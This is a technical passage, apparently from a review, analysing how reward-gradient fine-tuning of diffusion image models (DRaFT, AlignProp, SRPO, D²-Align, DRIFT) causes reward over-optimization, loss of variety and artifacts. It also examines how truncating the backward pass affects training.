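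The two kinds of penalty can give very different results. Moitra and colleagues illustrate this with an equal mixture of two Gaussians centered at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the reward −0.15(x − 2)². With λ = 0.15, the distance penalty moves every sample y to 1 + y/2, so the two groups end up centered at 0 and 2 and each keep half of the samples. The KL tilt at β = 1 centers the groups near −1.5 and 2 but cuts the left group's share to about 11%.

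In *WTF?!*, Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a cost based on the pretrained sampler, which is the least total squared push needed to steer a given noise sample to a given image. The optimum again treats each starting point separately. They compared this kind of transport with the KL tilt on a standard normal distribution, using a bump-shaped reward placed further and further from the center. Transport reached the higher reward, which is an advantage only where the reward can be trusted, and its lead grew as the bump moved into regions where p_ref had little mass.

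### Cases that behave differently

Some rewards cause no shortfall in variance. If p_ref = N(0, 1) again but the reward is linear, r(x) = hx, the slope is the same everywhere, so gradient ascent moves every image by hs and leaves the variance unchanged. The result is N(hs, 1), which exactly matches the tilt, N(h/β, 1), when the run stops at s = 1/β. A linear reward has no peak, so a run that never stops moves the images toward infinity without reducing their variety.

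The exact match depends on p_ref having the same variance in every direction. If its covariance matrix is Σ, free movement shifts the images by s·h, where h is now the gradient vector, while the tilt shifts them by Σh/β. Suppose p_ref has variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, as it might if the second direction led away from realistic images. With h = (1, 1) and β = 1, the tilt shifts the mean by (1, 0.01), and its KL divergence from p_ref is 0.505. A run stopped at s = 1 shifts the mean by (1, 1), and its KL divergence is 50.5.

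Beyler and Bach illustrate this with handwritten digits and a brightness reward. The gradient is the same for every pixel of every image, so following it would turn the black background gray instead of making the strokes brighter. The digits would remain as varied as before but look less and less like the data. Early stopping can therefore preserve variety without keeping the images realistic.

A restricted generator can also prevent collapse. With the quadratic reward, if training can change b but not a, the mean still approaches m, but the variance stays at 1 however long the run lasts. This is wider than the tilt, whose variance is β/(1+β). The resulting model is the best that training can reach under this restriction, with an average reward of −0.5 compared with 0 for the collapsed model. Training changes every image in the same way, so if b stood for a visual style, the images would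 all share one style but keep their full variety in everything else.

Stopping and scaling are not interchangeable once the reward is steeper in some directions than in others. In two dimensions, let p_ref be standard normal and

r(x) = −(4(x_1 − m_1)² + (x_2 − m_2)²)/2.

The generator has separate weights for each direction. Gradient ascent multiplies the initial spread by e^(−4s) in the steep direction and by e^(−s) in the shallow one. Scaling a finished run multiplies the initial spread in both directions by 1 − α.

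| Model | Mean, steep direction | Variance, steep direction | Mean, shallow direction | Variance, shallow direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, β = 1 | 0.80m_1 | 0.20 | 0.50m_2 | 0.50 |
| Stopped at s = log 2 | 0.94m_1 | 0.004 | 0.50m_2 | 0.25 |
| Finished, then scaled by α = 0.5 | 0.50m_1 | 0.25 | 0.50m_2 | 0.25 |

By the time the stopped run is halfway to the peak in the shallow direction, it has lost almost all variety in the steep direction. The scaled model keeps more variety there but makes less progress than the tilt. No choice of s or α reproduces the tilt in both directions. If the reward rises steeply with some artifact, early stopping would tend to keep most of it, because the model learns it first. Scaling would shrink the artifact along with everything else the model learned.

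Scaling is also less predictable in a diffusion model because sampling applies the same weights many times. A LoRA scale of 0.5 halves the change in the weights, but it need not produce images halfway between those of the pretrained and fine-tuned models. As a simplified example, suppose a sampler multiplies its input by a weight w at each of 50 steps. If fine-tuning lowers w from 1 to 0.95, the final output shrinks to 0.95^50, or about 8% of its original size. Halving the change in w gives 0.975^50, or about 28%, whereas the halfway point between the two outputs is about 54%.

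### How shared weights move images together

A real generator cannot move one image without affecting others, because all of them come from the same weights. Write x(z) for the image that the generator makes from noise z. A gradient step changes the weights by the average of what every image calls for, and that change then moves every image. Written out, the motion is

dx(z)/ds = E_z′[ κ(z, z′)·∇r(x(z′)) ],

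κ(z, z′) = (∂x(z)/∂θ)·(∂x(z′)/∂θ)ᵀ.

The matrix κ, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a weight change made for the image from z′ also moves the image from z. Under free movement, κ is zero for any two different images. For the generator that can only shift, κ is 1 for every pair, and all images move by the average gradient. For the generator x = az + b, κ is 1 + zz′. This generator reproduced free movement only because the gradient of a quadratic reward is linear in z, so two weights can match it exactly. They could not match the gradient of a reward with several peaks.

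Suppose two images lie on opposite sides of a valley in the reward, one with a gradient of −1 and the other with a gradient of +2. If they could move independently, they would climb to different peaks. A generator that can only shift all its images by the same amount moves both along the average gradient, +0.5. The first image's reward falls, and if the average gradient stays positive, that image crosses the valley and climbs towards the same peak as the second.

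With many images, even weak coupling can have this effect. Suppose the reward gradient of each of 1,000 images has two parts. The common part, such as "more saturated colors", has length 1 and is the same for every image. The individual part has length 10 and a direction particular to the image, and these parts cancel across the set. An image moving by itself would mostly follow its individual part. Now let κ be 1 between an image and itself and 0.1 between different images. Each image then moves by 0.0009 times its own gradient plus 0.1 times the average gradient. The individual part contributes 0.009 to its speed and the common part contributes 0.101, about eleven times as much, even though the common part is ten times smaller in each gradient.

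Shared weights can thus turn many local peaks into one style. Changes add up when they raise the score of most images in the same way, as changes to color, contrast, lighting and rendering technique plausibly do. By the time the slower changes to individual images matter, the images may have left the regions from which they would have reached separate peaks. The same applies across prompts, since an update made for "otter" also changes the images for "castle" wherever the network treats the two alike. For collapse across seeds, the weight changes must also cancel the effect of the starting noise, as shrinking a did in the Gaussian example.

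The numbers in this example are invented, and κ in a diffusion model is neither constant nor equal for all pairs. A network that responds strongly to the prompt would have weaker coupling between prompts and could keep their images more distinct.

Coupling can also help to keep images realistic. Suppose the generator is x = L(z + b), where the fixed matrix L represents layers that training doesn't change. Then p_ref has covariance Σ = LLᵀ, and with a linear reward, gradient ascent on b shifts the images by s·Σh. This shift is small in directions where p_ref hardly varies, and at s = 1/β it equals the tilt's shift. The pretrained layers here act as an implicit regularizer, which is absent when images move freely. How closely Stable Diffusion resembles this case is an empirical question.

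The sampling steps are also coupled because they all use the same weights. Beyler and Bach point out that a variant of Adjoint Matching that trains only on the last steps can therefore still change the early ones.

None of these calculations guarantees convergence for a real network. J has a single peak as a function of the weights in the Gaussian example, but it may have many stationary points for a deep network. Beyler and Bach note for their own method that a finite set of weights cannot change the sampler in every direction, so a zero gradient in the weights is a weaker condition than optimality. The shift-only generator is an example, since it converges to b = m even though the reward gradient is still nonzero at almost every image. Clark and colleagues train LoRA weights with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, so the path and training time s derived for plain gradient ascent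 do not apply directly.

Backpropagation can miss the intended solution even with an explicit penalty. Mammadov and colleagues tried direct backpropagation on their transport-penalized objective, using a network that jumps from noise to image in a few large steps. The rewards of the finished images rose, but the network did not learn the corresponding step-by-step motion. They called this reward hacking and switched to a regression loss.

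## What training runs show: one image, one style, or artifacts

Published training runs have ended in one image for every prompt, one style across many prompts, or artifacts that raise the score without improving the picture. Few research groups measured how much variety their models lost, so much of the evidence is their descriptions and sample images.

### One image for every prompt

The fastest collapse happened in an early version of AlignProp that backpropagated through every sampling step. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate the same image for every prompt within two epochs, so AlignProp uses random truncation lengths.

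They don't name the reward or the prompts for this run, and how to interpret the result depends on both. Their main experiments used the aesthetic predictor with 50 animal names, and HPSv2 with 2,400 prompts. Under the aesthetic predictor, one image for every prompt can be optimal, so the run may have just reached the optimum quickly. Under HPSv2, no single image is likely to score best for thousands of prompts, so a collapse across prompts would suggest unstable training.

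When Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic predictor, the images improved at first and then became very similar. The 45 prompts were names of common animals, and a run had 2,000 updates with four images each, or about 180 images per animal. Clark and colleagues describe the end point as a single high-reward image, and they report this pattern collectively for the methods they compared, which included ReFL. Their description implies collapse across both prompts and seeds, but they didn't measure the two separately.

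Reward scores can't reveal this kind of collapse. After 100 epochs with random truncation, AlignProp's average aesthetic score rose from 5.73 to 8.94 on its training animals and from 5.64 to 8.71 on new animals. Prabhudesai and colleagues present the score on new animals as evidence of generalization, but a generator that drew the same picture for every animal would score equally well on both sets.

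The human comparisons have a similar limitation. When the reward was HPSv2, raters preferred AlignProp's image quality to Stable Diffusion's in 79.2% of responses. But they compared images for one prompt at a time, so they could not tell whether images for different prompts shared a style.

### One style across many prompts

Clark and colleagues got a milder result when they trained with preference rewards on a large set of prompts. They ran 10,000 updates with 16 images each, using prompts from HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2. They describe the models trained with DRaFT-1 on HPSv2 alone or PickScore alone as overfit, with less diversity and photorealism, but don't report that the models produced the same image for every prompt.

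Clark and colleagues then trained DRaFT-LV for twice as long on a weighted sum of 10 times PickScore, 2 times HPSv2, and 0.05 times the aesthetic score. Its images were more detailed and stylized than Stable Diffusion's, and some matched their prompts better. For "a raccoon washing dishes", the fine-tuned model almost always drew what the prompt described, while the original did so less than half the time. However, the fine-tuned model also drew detailed images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. The style collapsed even though two of the three rewards depend on the prompt, but the subject still followed the prompt. For the published samples, they reduced the LoRA scale to 0.75 to limit overfitting.

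A model trained to maximize the HPSv2 reward, with only the 45 animal names as prompts, also applied the learned style to other subjects. Sharing weights across prompts would produce this effect.

The table gives average HPSv2 scores on the HPDv2 test prompts for the same experiments. These scores suggest how much of the improvement is specific to one reward model.

| Model | Training reward | Training prompts | HPSv2 score |
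|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | none | none | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT-LV | HPSv2 | HPDv2 | 0.3536 |
| DRaFT-LV | HPSv2 | Pick-a-Pic | 0.3349 |
| DRaFT-LV | PickScore | HPDv2 | 0.2870 |

Changing the training prompts preserves 78% of the gain over Stable Diffusion, but changing the reward preserves only 21%. HPSv2 and PickScore both aim to predict which image people prefer, so if training mainly made images more appealing, more of the gain should survive the change of reward. Some of the shortfall may reflect real differences between the two groups of raters, but most of what raises HPSv2 seems to be specific to that reward.

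### Artifacts

Training on other rewards visibly damaged the images. Clark and colleagues trained on CLIP similarity, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The score rose, but image quality fell after many updates. They also rewarded images for being hard to compress as JPEG files, measured by the squared error between an image and its compressed version. Too much training on this reward filled the images with fine texture, removed much of their meaning, and gave one octopus more than eight arms.

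In a third experiment, the prompt named one animal, such as a mouse, and the reward was an image classifier's confidence that the picture showed a cat. The fine-tuned generator kept the mouse's shape but gave it cat-like texture, which was enough to fool the classifier. The gradient had exploited a shortcut in the classifier, which was easy to recognize because the target label was deliberately wrong. Aesthetic and preference models may have similar shortcuts that are harder to recognize.

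### Two failed attempts to restore variety

Clark and colleagues tried two ways to prevent collapse with the aesthetic reward. They first applied dropout to the aesthetic predictor, switching off a random part of the network each time it scored an image. Even when they dropped 95% of the units, the images still collapsed.

With dropout, the predictor's average output is still a fixed function of the image, so the objective is still linear in the distribution of generated images and a single image can still maximize it. Dropout would help if collapse depended on errors that change with which units are active, but it can't remove a bias that all versions of the predictor share.

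They next added a reward for differences between images in the same training batch. Unlike dropout, this can change the optimum. They tried measuring the differences with Euclidean distance and with LPIPS, a distance between neural-network features designed to match perceived differences. Neither gave satisfactory results. A large weight on LPIPS increased variety within a batch but lowered the aesthetic score and made the images overly stylized.

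The way the images were paired may have contributed to the failure. To save computation, the diversity term compared each image only with the one in the same position of the reversed batch, so a batch of four gave two pairs instead of the possible six. If each prompt is an independent draw from the 45 animals, about 98% of these pairs show different animals. The term would then mostly reward differences between prompts and put very little direct pressure on the model to vary one animal across seeds. A generator could satisfy it by giving each picture its own exaggerated look, which fits the stylized images that resulted.

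### FLUX: higher scores without better images

Later experiments used FLUX.1-dev, a newer text-to-image model from Black Forest Labs. It uses flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion, and its network predicts the direction of travel between noise and image. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned FLUX with their own implementations of ReFL and DRaFT-LV. They used HPSv2.1, an updated HPSv2, as the reward and took the prompts from HPDv2.

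Trained annotators rated images for 500 prompts, with five annotators per prompt. The last three columns below give the percentage of ratings in the top category, "excellent".

| Model | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.289 | 1.115 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 1.195 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 1.178 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
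| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 1.223 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 1.118 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

ReFL raised both automatic scores while its human ratings fell, which is reward over-optimization. DRaFT-LV also raised both scores, but its human ratings stayed close to the original model's. These results come from one implementation of each method, by a group with a competing method. Still, they contrast with the clear human preference for AlignProp over Stable Diffusion 1.5. A likely reason is that FLUX started out much better. Shen and colleagues point out that current reward models were trained on images from older generators, judged on coarse criteria. Such reward models can distinguish bad images from decent ones, but may not help much in improving images that are already good.

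They also list the artifacts that each reward model encourages. HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish images, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones. They cite other work that found a bias towards smooth images with little detail. In their view, training only the last sampling steps makes these artifacts worse, because those steps determine color and texture.

Direct-Align was meant to remove that restriction. It adds a known noise sample to a finished image and has the network remove only a small part of it. Subtracting the rest of the known noise recovers a clean image, which the reward model can score even when the starting point was very noisy. The reward gradient can then train early steps as well as late ones. In the table, however, Direct-Align alone raised the automatic scores and lowered the human ratings, so extending training to early steps did not prevent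 over-optimization.

The large improvement came with SRPO (Semantic Relative Preference Optimization), which builds on Direct-Align but changes the reward. It scores each image against two versions of the prompt, one with a phrase for a desired quality, such as realism, and one with a phrase for an unwanted quality. The reward is the difference,

r(x) = f(x)·(C_1 − C_2),

where f(x) is the reward model's embedding of the image, and C_1 and C_2 are its embeddings of the two prompts. If redness raises the score by the same amount for both prompts, subtraction cancels that part of the score. SRPO also applies the penalty and the reward at different noise levels.

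SRPO scored no higher than FLUX on HPSv2.1, although annotators rated its images far more highly. The same reward network can therefore produce either artifacts or better images, depending on how training uses it. SRPO has no KL penalty, but it deliberately pushes images towards one quality, which could narrow their style. Shen and colleagues did not measure diversity in their evaluation.

### Variety across prompts on FLUX

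*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures the variety of images from FLUX, including a version trained with SRPO. The paper uses "preference mode collapse" to mean that a model converges on a narrow range of high-scoring images, for example with one style or constant overexposure.

Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts split equally into four groups, which explicitly vary a person's identity, artistic style, layout or photographic tone. It therefore measures whether images differ across prompts when they should, and isn't designed to measure variety across seeds for one prompt.

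The comparison includes DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods that use reward scores but not their gradients. Chen and colleagues also tested their own method, D²-Align, which uses reward gradients. Lower values mean more variety in the identity column, while higher values mean more variety in the style, layout and tone columns.

| Model | Reward | Identity | Style | Layout | Tone | HPSv2.1 |
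|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | none | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| SRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |
| D²-Align | HPSv2.1 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |
| DanceGRPO | HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 | 0.333 |
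| Flow-GRPO | HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 | 0.343 |

(The two groups report different HPSv2.1 scores for unmodified FLUX, so only scores within one table are comparable.)

Flow-GRPO reached the highest HPSv2.1 score and lost the most variety, including three quarters of its style coverage. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and kept the same look when prompts specified black-and-white or dark images. SRPO's images were at least as varied as FLUX's in identity, style and layout, but somewhat less varied in tone. But SRPO scored lower than FLUX on HPSv2.1, so its results are little evidence of what happens when training raises that reward.

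D²-Align is more informative, because its HPSv2.1 score rose while its variety did not fall. Chen and colleagues start from the observation that HPSv2.1 overrates glossy images. When they added the word "realistic" to the prompt given to the reward model, the score of a glossy image dropped. D²-Align replaces such hand-picked words with a learned vector b. From the reward model's embedding e of the prompt, it computes

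e_+ = normalize(e + b), e_− = normalize(e − b),

ẽ = e_− + ω(e_+ − e_−), with ω = 1.5,

and scores images against ẽ instead of e. The method first trains b with the generator frozen, then trains the generator with b frozen. The generator's loss is simply the negative of the corrected reward, with no KL term.

It's unclear why this works. The vector b is trained to raise the corrected reward of the frozen generator's images, and that step doesn't use human judgments of gloss or variety. But the correction seems to matter, since Chen and colleagues got worse results in an ablation that used the uncorrected reward. They don't include ReFL or DRaFT in the diversity comparison, so the table has no figure for ordinary direct reward backpropagation on FLUX.

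### A distilled model with several safeguards

Hyper-SD, from ByteDance, combines reward gradients with other training. Ren and colleagues distilled Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, meaning that they trained a fast model to imitate a slower one. Besides using the cap on the reward and the segmentation loss, they keep the reward-trained weights in a separate LoRA because, they write, feedback training "may unintentionally alter the output domain". Users can then balance image quality against similarity to the original outputs.

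For one-step generation, they also combine feedback training with a distillation loss whose gradient approximates that of the KL divergence from the teacher model's distribution. This loss is close to the KL penalty that DRaFT and AlignProp omit, because it compares the model's own outputs with the teacher's.

Ren and colleagues evaluate Hyper-SD with the LAION aesthetic predictor, CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and a user study. With one sampling step, its SDXL version scored 0.51 points higher on aesthetics than SDXL-Lightning, another fast model. But the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward were also training rewards, so higher scores on them are weak evidence of better images. None of the evaluations measures variety, so it is unclear whether the cap or the KL-like loss prevented any collapse.

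### A flawed reward or a flawed objective

Clark and colleagues treat collapse as a sign that the reward is deficient. On this view, training exposes a gap between what the reward model scores highly and what people want, and the remedy is to improve the reward. Chen and colleagues similarly blame reward models' biases. Liu and colleagues, who developed DRIFT, accept that imperfect rewards contribute, but argue that maximizing expected reward would cause collapse even without those imperfections.

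This disagreement is partly about wording. If people want variety, a reward that scores one image at a time leaves out something they want, so it's reasonable to call it deficient. It's more useful to ask whether scoring each image more accurately would stop the collapse.

Changing the reward does seem to help with collapse across prompts or in style. Clark and colleagues trained on the same 45 animals with different rewards. The aesthetic predictor led to a single image, while HPSv2 led to a common style with different subjects, though they may have chosen the HPSv2 samples from before any further collapse. On FLUX, adding CLIP to the reward restored most of the variety in identity that DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO had lost, although style coverage under DanceGRPO fell further. Both models also ended with lower HPSv2.1 scores, so some of the recovery may have come from optimizing that reward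 less.

D²-Align helps with this last problem. It reached the same HPSv2.1 score as Flow-GRPO with CLIP, 0.343, with more variety in all four categories. A high score therefore doesn't require as much collapse across prompts as Flow-GRPO produced. But the two methods differ in more than their rewards, so the correction may not account for all of the difference in variety.

Collapse across seeds is harder to attribute to inaccurate scores, since even a perfect reward permits it. Liu and colleagues measured diversity across seeds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore as the reward. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares the scores of several images for the same prompt, reduced DreamSim diversity from the pretrained model's 0.75 to 0.38. DRIFT, which adds a bonus for variety among those images, kept it at 0.57 at a matched reward. High PickScores therefore don't require images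 as similar as GRPO's, so inaccuracies in PickScore can't by themselves explain all of the diversity lost under GRPO.

The variety bonus uses DreamSim, so a gain on that measure is less surprising. But DRIFT also had a higher Vendi Score, which estimates the number of effectively distinct images in a set. It scored 44.9, compared with 36.9 for GRPO, though both were well below the pretrained model's 79.0. DRIFT was also more diverse than GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but its advantage was smaller. Its DreamSim diversity there was 0.47, compared with 0.38 for GRPO and 0.65 before training.

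The bonus that Liu and colleagues add appears to change the objective, although they claim it leaves the set of optimal generators unchanged. By their own calculation, the bonus over a full sampling run adds up to a multiple of the diversity of the finished images, so two generators with the same average PickScore but different diversity would receive different total rewards. A changed objective would also explain the bonus's success better than the claimed equivalence does.

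They propose a second cause, in the training process. Once a model stops producing certain images, it receives no gradient from them, so nothing in later training encourages it to produce them again. A KL penalty computed on generated images has the same limitation, and adding one to GRPO raised DreamSim diversity only from 0.38 to 0.42. The argument also applies to direct reward backpropagation, which scores only the images that the current model generates.

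Two other components of DRIFT, neither of which changes the reward model, give some support to this explanation. The first generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a subset of images that are close together and tend to have similar rewards. At matched reward, this preserved 9% to 31% more diversity, depending on the measure, than training on a subset with widely spread rewards. The second adds random noise to the prompt embedding during training and preserved 3% to 15% more diversity. Adding the noise only at test time made no noticeable difference. Inaccurate scores alone would not predict these effects, nor would the linearity of expected reward. These results suggest that the path training takes affects how much variety survives.

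All the DRIFT runs used policy gradients, which make high-scoring samples more likely without using the reward's gradient. The choice of training images could therefore matter less in DRaFT or AlignProp, where that gradient gives a direction for improving even a low-scoring image.

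## Shortening the backward pass: what ablations of truncation show

AlignProp and DRaFT-K both shorten the backward pass, but for seemingly opposite reasons. Prabhudesai and colleagues wanted to prevent collapse, after full backpropagation produced the same image for every prompt, while Clark and colleagues found that truncation made the reward rise faster. Writing out the full gradient shows what truncation removes and why it could have either effect.

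### The terms that truncation drops

Combining the two lines of the DDIM sampler gives

x_{t−1} = (a_{t−1}/a_t)·x_t + b_t·ε_θ(x_t, c, t), with b_t = σ_{t−1} − a_{t−1}·σ_t/a_t.

Let D_s = ∂x_{s−1}/∂x_s, the matrix that turns a small change in the input of step s into a change in its output. By the chain rule, the full gradient for one prompt and noise sample is

g_T = Σ_{t=1…T} (∂r/∂x_0)·D_1·D_2·…·D_{t−1}·b_t·(∂ε_θ(x_t, c, t)/∂θ)

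D_s = (a_{s−1}/a_s)·I + b_s·(∂ε_θ/∂x_s)

The term for the last step, t = 1, contains no D matrix. With 50 steps, the term for the first step contains 49 of them, and each requires a backward pass through the denoiser.

DRaFT-K keeps only the terms up to t = K, while AlignProp, which draws K at random, keeps late terms more often than early ones. Dividing each term by its probability of being kept would make AlignProp's average update equal to the full gradient, but it would multiply the terms kept least often by about 50 and make the updates much noisier.

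### Why the truncated update is not the gradient of J

Let F(θ′, θ) be the average reward when the last K steps use weights θ′ and the earlier steps use θ. The real sampler uses the same weights at every step, so its average reward is J(θ) = F(θ, θ). The gradient of J includes the effect of changing both arguments, but DRaFT-K includes only the effect of changing θ′. Its gradient would be correct if the last K steps had their own weights, but the update changes the weights at every step. Clark and colleagues accordingly describe full DRaFT as unbiased and their truncated variants as biased.

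The bias can reverse the direction of training. Suppose a two-step sampler has one weight w, with x_1 = x_2 + 2w and x_0 = x_1 − w. Then x_0 = x_2 + w, so raising w raises the output. With K = 1, the gradient treats x_1 as a constant and includes only the −w term. If the reward grows with x_0, the truncated update lowers w and therefore the reward. DRaFT-1 works well in practice, so the direct effects of the weights at different steps of Stable Diffusion presumably don't oppose each other this strongly.

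### Scoring an average image

ReFL has a second source of bias because it scores the one-step guess x̂_0. Pretraining minimizes squared error, so a well-trained denoiser's guess is the average of the clean images that could have produced x_t. ReFL therefore replaces E[r(x_0) | x_t] with r(E[x_0 | x_t]). The two agree if the reward is linear over the possible images, but generally not otherwise. If x_t is equally likely to become an otter facing left or an otter facing right, the average is a blur of both, which may score badly even if both sharp pictures score well.

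With the quadratic reward r(x) = −(x − m)²/2, the difference is easy to calculate:

E[r(x_0) | x_t] = r(E[x_0 | x_t]) − v/2,

where v is the variance of the images that x_t could become. Scoring the average drops the −v/2, which penalizes this remaining spread. It doesn't protect variety across seeds, though, because different seeds lead to different guesses, and the reward pulls all of them towards m.

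The difference shrinks late in sampling, when x_t leaves little undetermined. At the last step, the guess is the finished image, so ReFL restricted to that step is the same as DRaFT-1. (Guidance and fine-tuning also change the denoiser, so x̂_0 is only roughly an average in a real run.)

### Why truncation leaves the collapsed solution in place

Every term in the gradient has ∂r/∂x_0 as a factor. If a model has collapsed to a single image x* at a peak of the reward, where ∇r = 0, every term is zero for every noise sample, and so is the update, whether K is 1, 50 or random. The same holds for ReFL and DRaFT-LV if the denoiser also returns x* from the noisier images they use, as a fully collapsed model would. Truncation can change how a run approaches collapse and how long it takes, but training can still stop at the collapsed model.

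In a simple case, truncation changes only the speed. Let each of T steps multiply its input by a shared weight w, which starts at 1, and let the reward be −x²/2. The starting noise is standard normal, so the output has variance w^(2T). Each step's term contributes the same amount, −w^(2T−1), to the average gradient, and gradient ascent gives

dw/ds = −K·w^(2T−1).

A run with K = 1 therefore takes T times as long as full backpropagation, but it passes through the same models. At equal reward, runs with different K have the same variance.

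However, the argument doesn't prove that a truncated run will reach the collapsed solution. If the reward in the earlier two-step example peaks at m, the update with K = 1 is zero at x_0 = m but moves w away from that solution whenever x_0 is slightly off. A truncated run can also stall where the terms it keeps cancel across images but the terms it drops would not. The update is also zero when many different outputs sit on separate peaks of the reward. Only experiments can show which of these outcomes occurs in a real network.

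### DRaFT's ablation: short backward passes score higher

Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 for 10,000 updates at each of five truncation lengths. The table gives the average score on the HPDv2 test prompts.

| Truncation length K | HPSv2 score | Gain over the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 0.2695 | – |
| 1 | 0.3467 | 0.0772 |
| 5 | 0.3500 | 0.0805 |
| 10 | 0.3431 | 0.0736 |
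| 30 | 0.3116 | 0.0421 |
| 50 (full DRaFT) | 0.3033 | 0.0338 |

Full backpropagation achieved only 42% of the gain of K = 5, even though each of its updates took more computation. The five lengths ranked in the same order in all four categories of test prompt. The differences among K = 1, 5 and 10 are small enough that they could change in a repeat run, but the drop at K = 30 and 50 is large. With the aesthetic reward, performance also fell as K increased beyond 10.

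This result is surprising because the exact gradient is the direction in which a very small step raises the reward most. Clark and colleagues attribute it to exploding gradients. The gradient's length grew sharply with K, as it would if the D matrices tended to stretch changes passing through them. If each matrix stretched a change by 10%, 49 of them would multiply it by about 107.

One test of this explanation varied gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit. The test used PickScore as the reward and limits from 0.001 to 1,000. The tightest limit improved full DRaFT substantially, and the loosest hindered its training. DRaFT-1 performed almost identically at every limit. Clipping therefore helps with long backward passes, but full DRaFT still did worse than DRaFT-1.

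Clipping helps, which suggests that the problem is uneven gradients more than large ones. DRaFT uses AdamW, which already divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so gradients that were always 100 times larger would make little difference. But if a few batches produce far larger gradients than the rest, they can dominate that average and the direction of many later updates. Clipping limits their influence, but it can't correct a gradient that points in an unhelpful direction.

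Clark and colleagues also measured the angle between the DRaFT-1 gradient and the gradients for larger K. Beyond K = 30, the two were nearly orthogonal. A DRaFT-1 step can still raise the reward when this happens. Suppose the terms for earlier steps add up to a vector that is orthogonal to the DRaFT-1 gradient and ten times as long. The angle between the DRaFT-1 gradient and the full gradient would be about 84 degrees, but a small DRaFT-1 step would raise the reward as much as if the extra terms were zero.

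### A one-step gradient changes the whole sampling process

Truncation does not appear to act as an implicit regularizer by confining the changes to the last sampling steps. Clark and colleagues tested this by using the pretrained weights for the first steps and the LoRA fine-tuned weights for the last M. Although DRaFT-1 had been trained through one step, the images changed substantially only when M was at least 10 to 20. When they instead used the fine-tuned weights first and then switched them off, they found that applying LoRA early in sampling also mattered.

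So the update generalizes from the last step to the others, as the shared weights would suggest.

Prabhudesai and colleagues ran a similar test on AlignProp, switching LoRA off for ten sampling steps at a time. The early steps mainly affected the image's content, and the late steps affected fine detail. A one-step gradient can therefore change content as well as detail, but those changes are based on what would improve an almost finished image.

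### AlignProp's ablation: the opposite order

Prabhudesai and colleagues also used HPSv2 to compare truncation lengths, but longer backward passes earned higher rewards. After 100 epochs, the average reward was 2.91 with K = 1, 3.14 with K = 10 and 3.30 with random K. Their scores appear to be on a scale ten times larger than DRaFT's, so the table divides them by ten.

| | DRaFT | AlignProp |
|---|---|---|
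| Pretrained model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Training prompts | HPDv2 training set | 2,400 prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark |
| Training length | 10,000 updates | 100 epochs |
| Learning rate | 0.0002, then decaying | 0.001 |
| Score before fine-tuning | 0.2695 | 0.274 |
| Score with K = 1 | 0.3467 | 0.291 |
| Score with K = 10 | 0.3431 | 0.314 |
| Score with a longer backward pass | 0.3033 (K = 50) | 0.330 (random K) |

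The K = 1 runs differ most, with DRaFT-1 gaining 0.077 and AlignProp's version gaining 0.017. Even AlignProp's best run gained only 0.056. The prompts differ, but probably not enough to explain a fourfold difference. AlignProp's K = 1 run therefore seems to have ended well before reaching the highest reward a one-step gradient can achieve. AlignProp's ablation may show that longer passes raise the reward faster under those settings, but it doesn't show that they eventually reach a higher reward.

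A learning rate that suits one truncation length may be poor for another. Clark and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for all their variants, and AlignProp's learning rate was five times DRaFT's initial rate. Neither group reports tuning the rate separately for each K, so both orderings could partly reflect which length the shared settings suited.

Random K also differs from a fixed K with a similar average. AlignProp's K averages 25, but about three in ten of its updates backpropagate through fewer than 15 steps. These shorter updates are less exposed to exploding gradients and may keep training stable. The two papers don't directly contradict each other about long backward passes, because DRaFT's ablation has no random K and AlignProp's has no fixed K above 10.

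Under full backpropagation, AlignProp's early version collapsed within two epochs, while DRaFT trained for 10,000 updates without collapsing, though it gained less reward. Prabhudesai and colleagues interpret AlignProp's collapse as over-optimization. Exploding gradients could also explain it, since a few very large or badly directed updates could damage the model enough to make it ignore the prompt. Clark and colleagues clipped gradients in all their experiments, which may have prevented this. If exploding gradients caused the collapse, truncation helped AlignProp by stabilizing training and need not have limited reward optimization.

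The same group later introduced VADER, a method for video, in *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024). In their experiments, VADER backpropagates through a single sampling step, the shortest possible backward pass. They report competitive results with much less memory than a longer pass. They don't revisit the image ablation, but their choice suggests that long passes are not always better.

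### Training early steps without the exploding gradient

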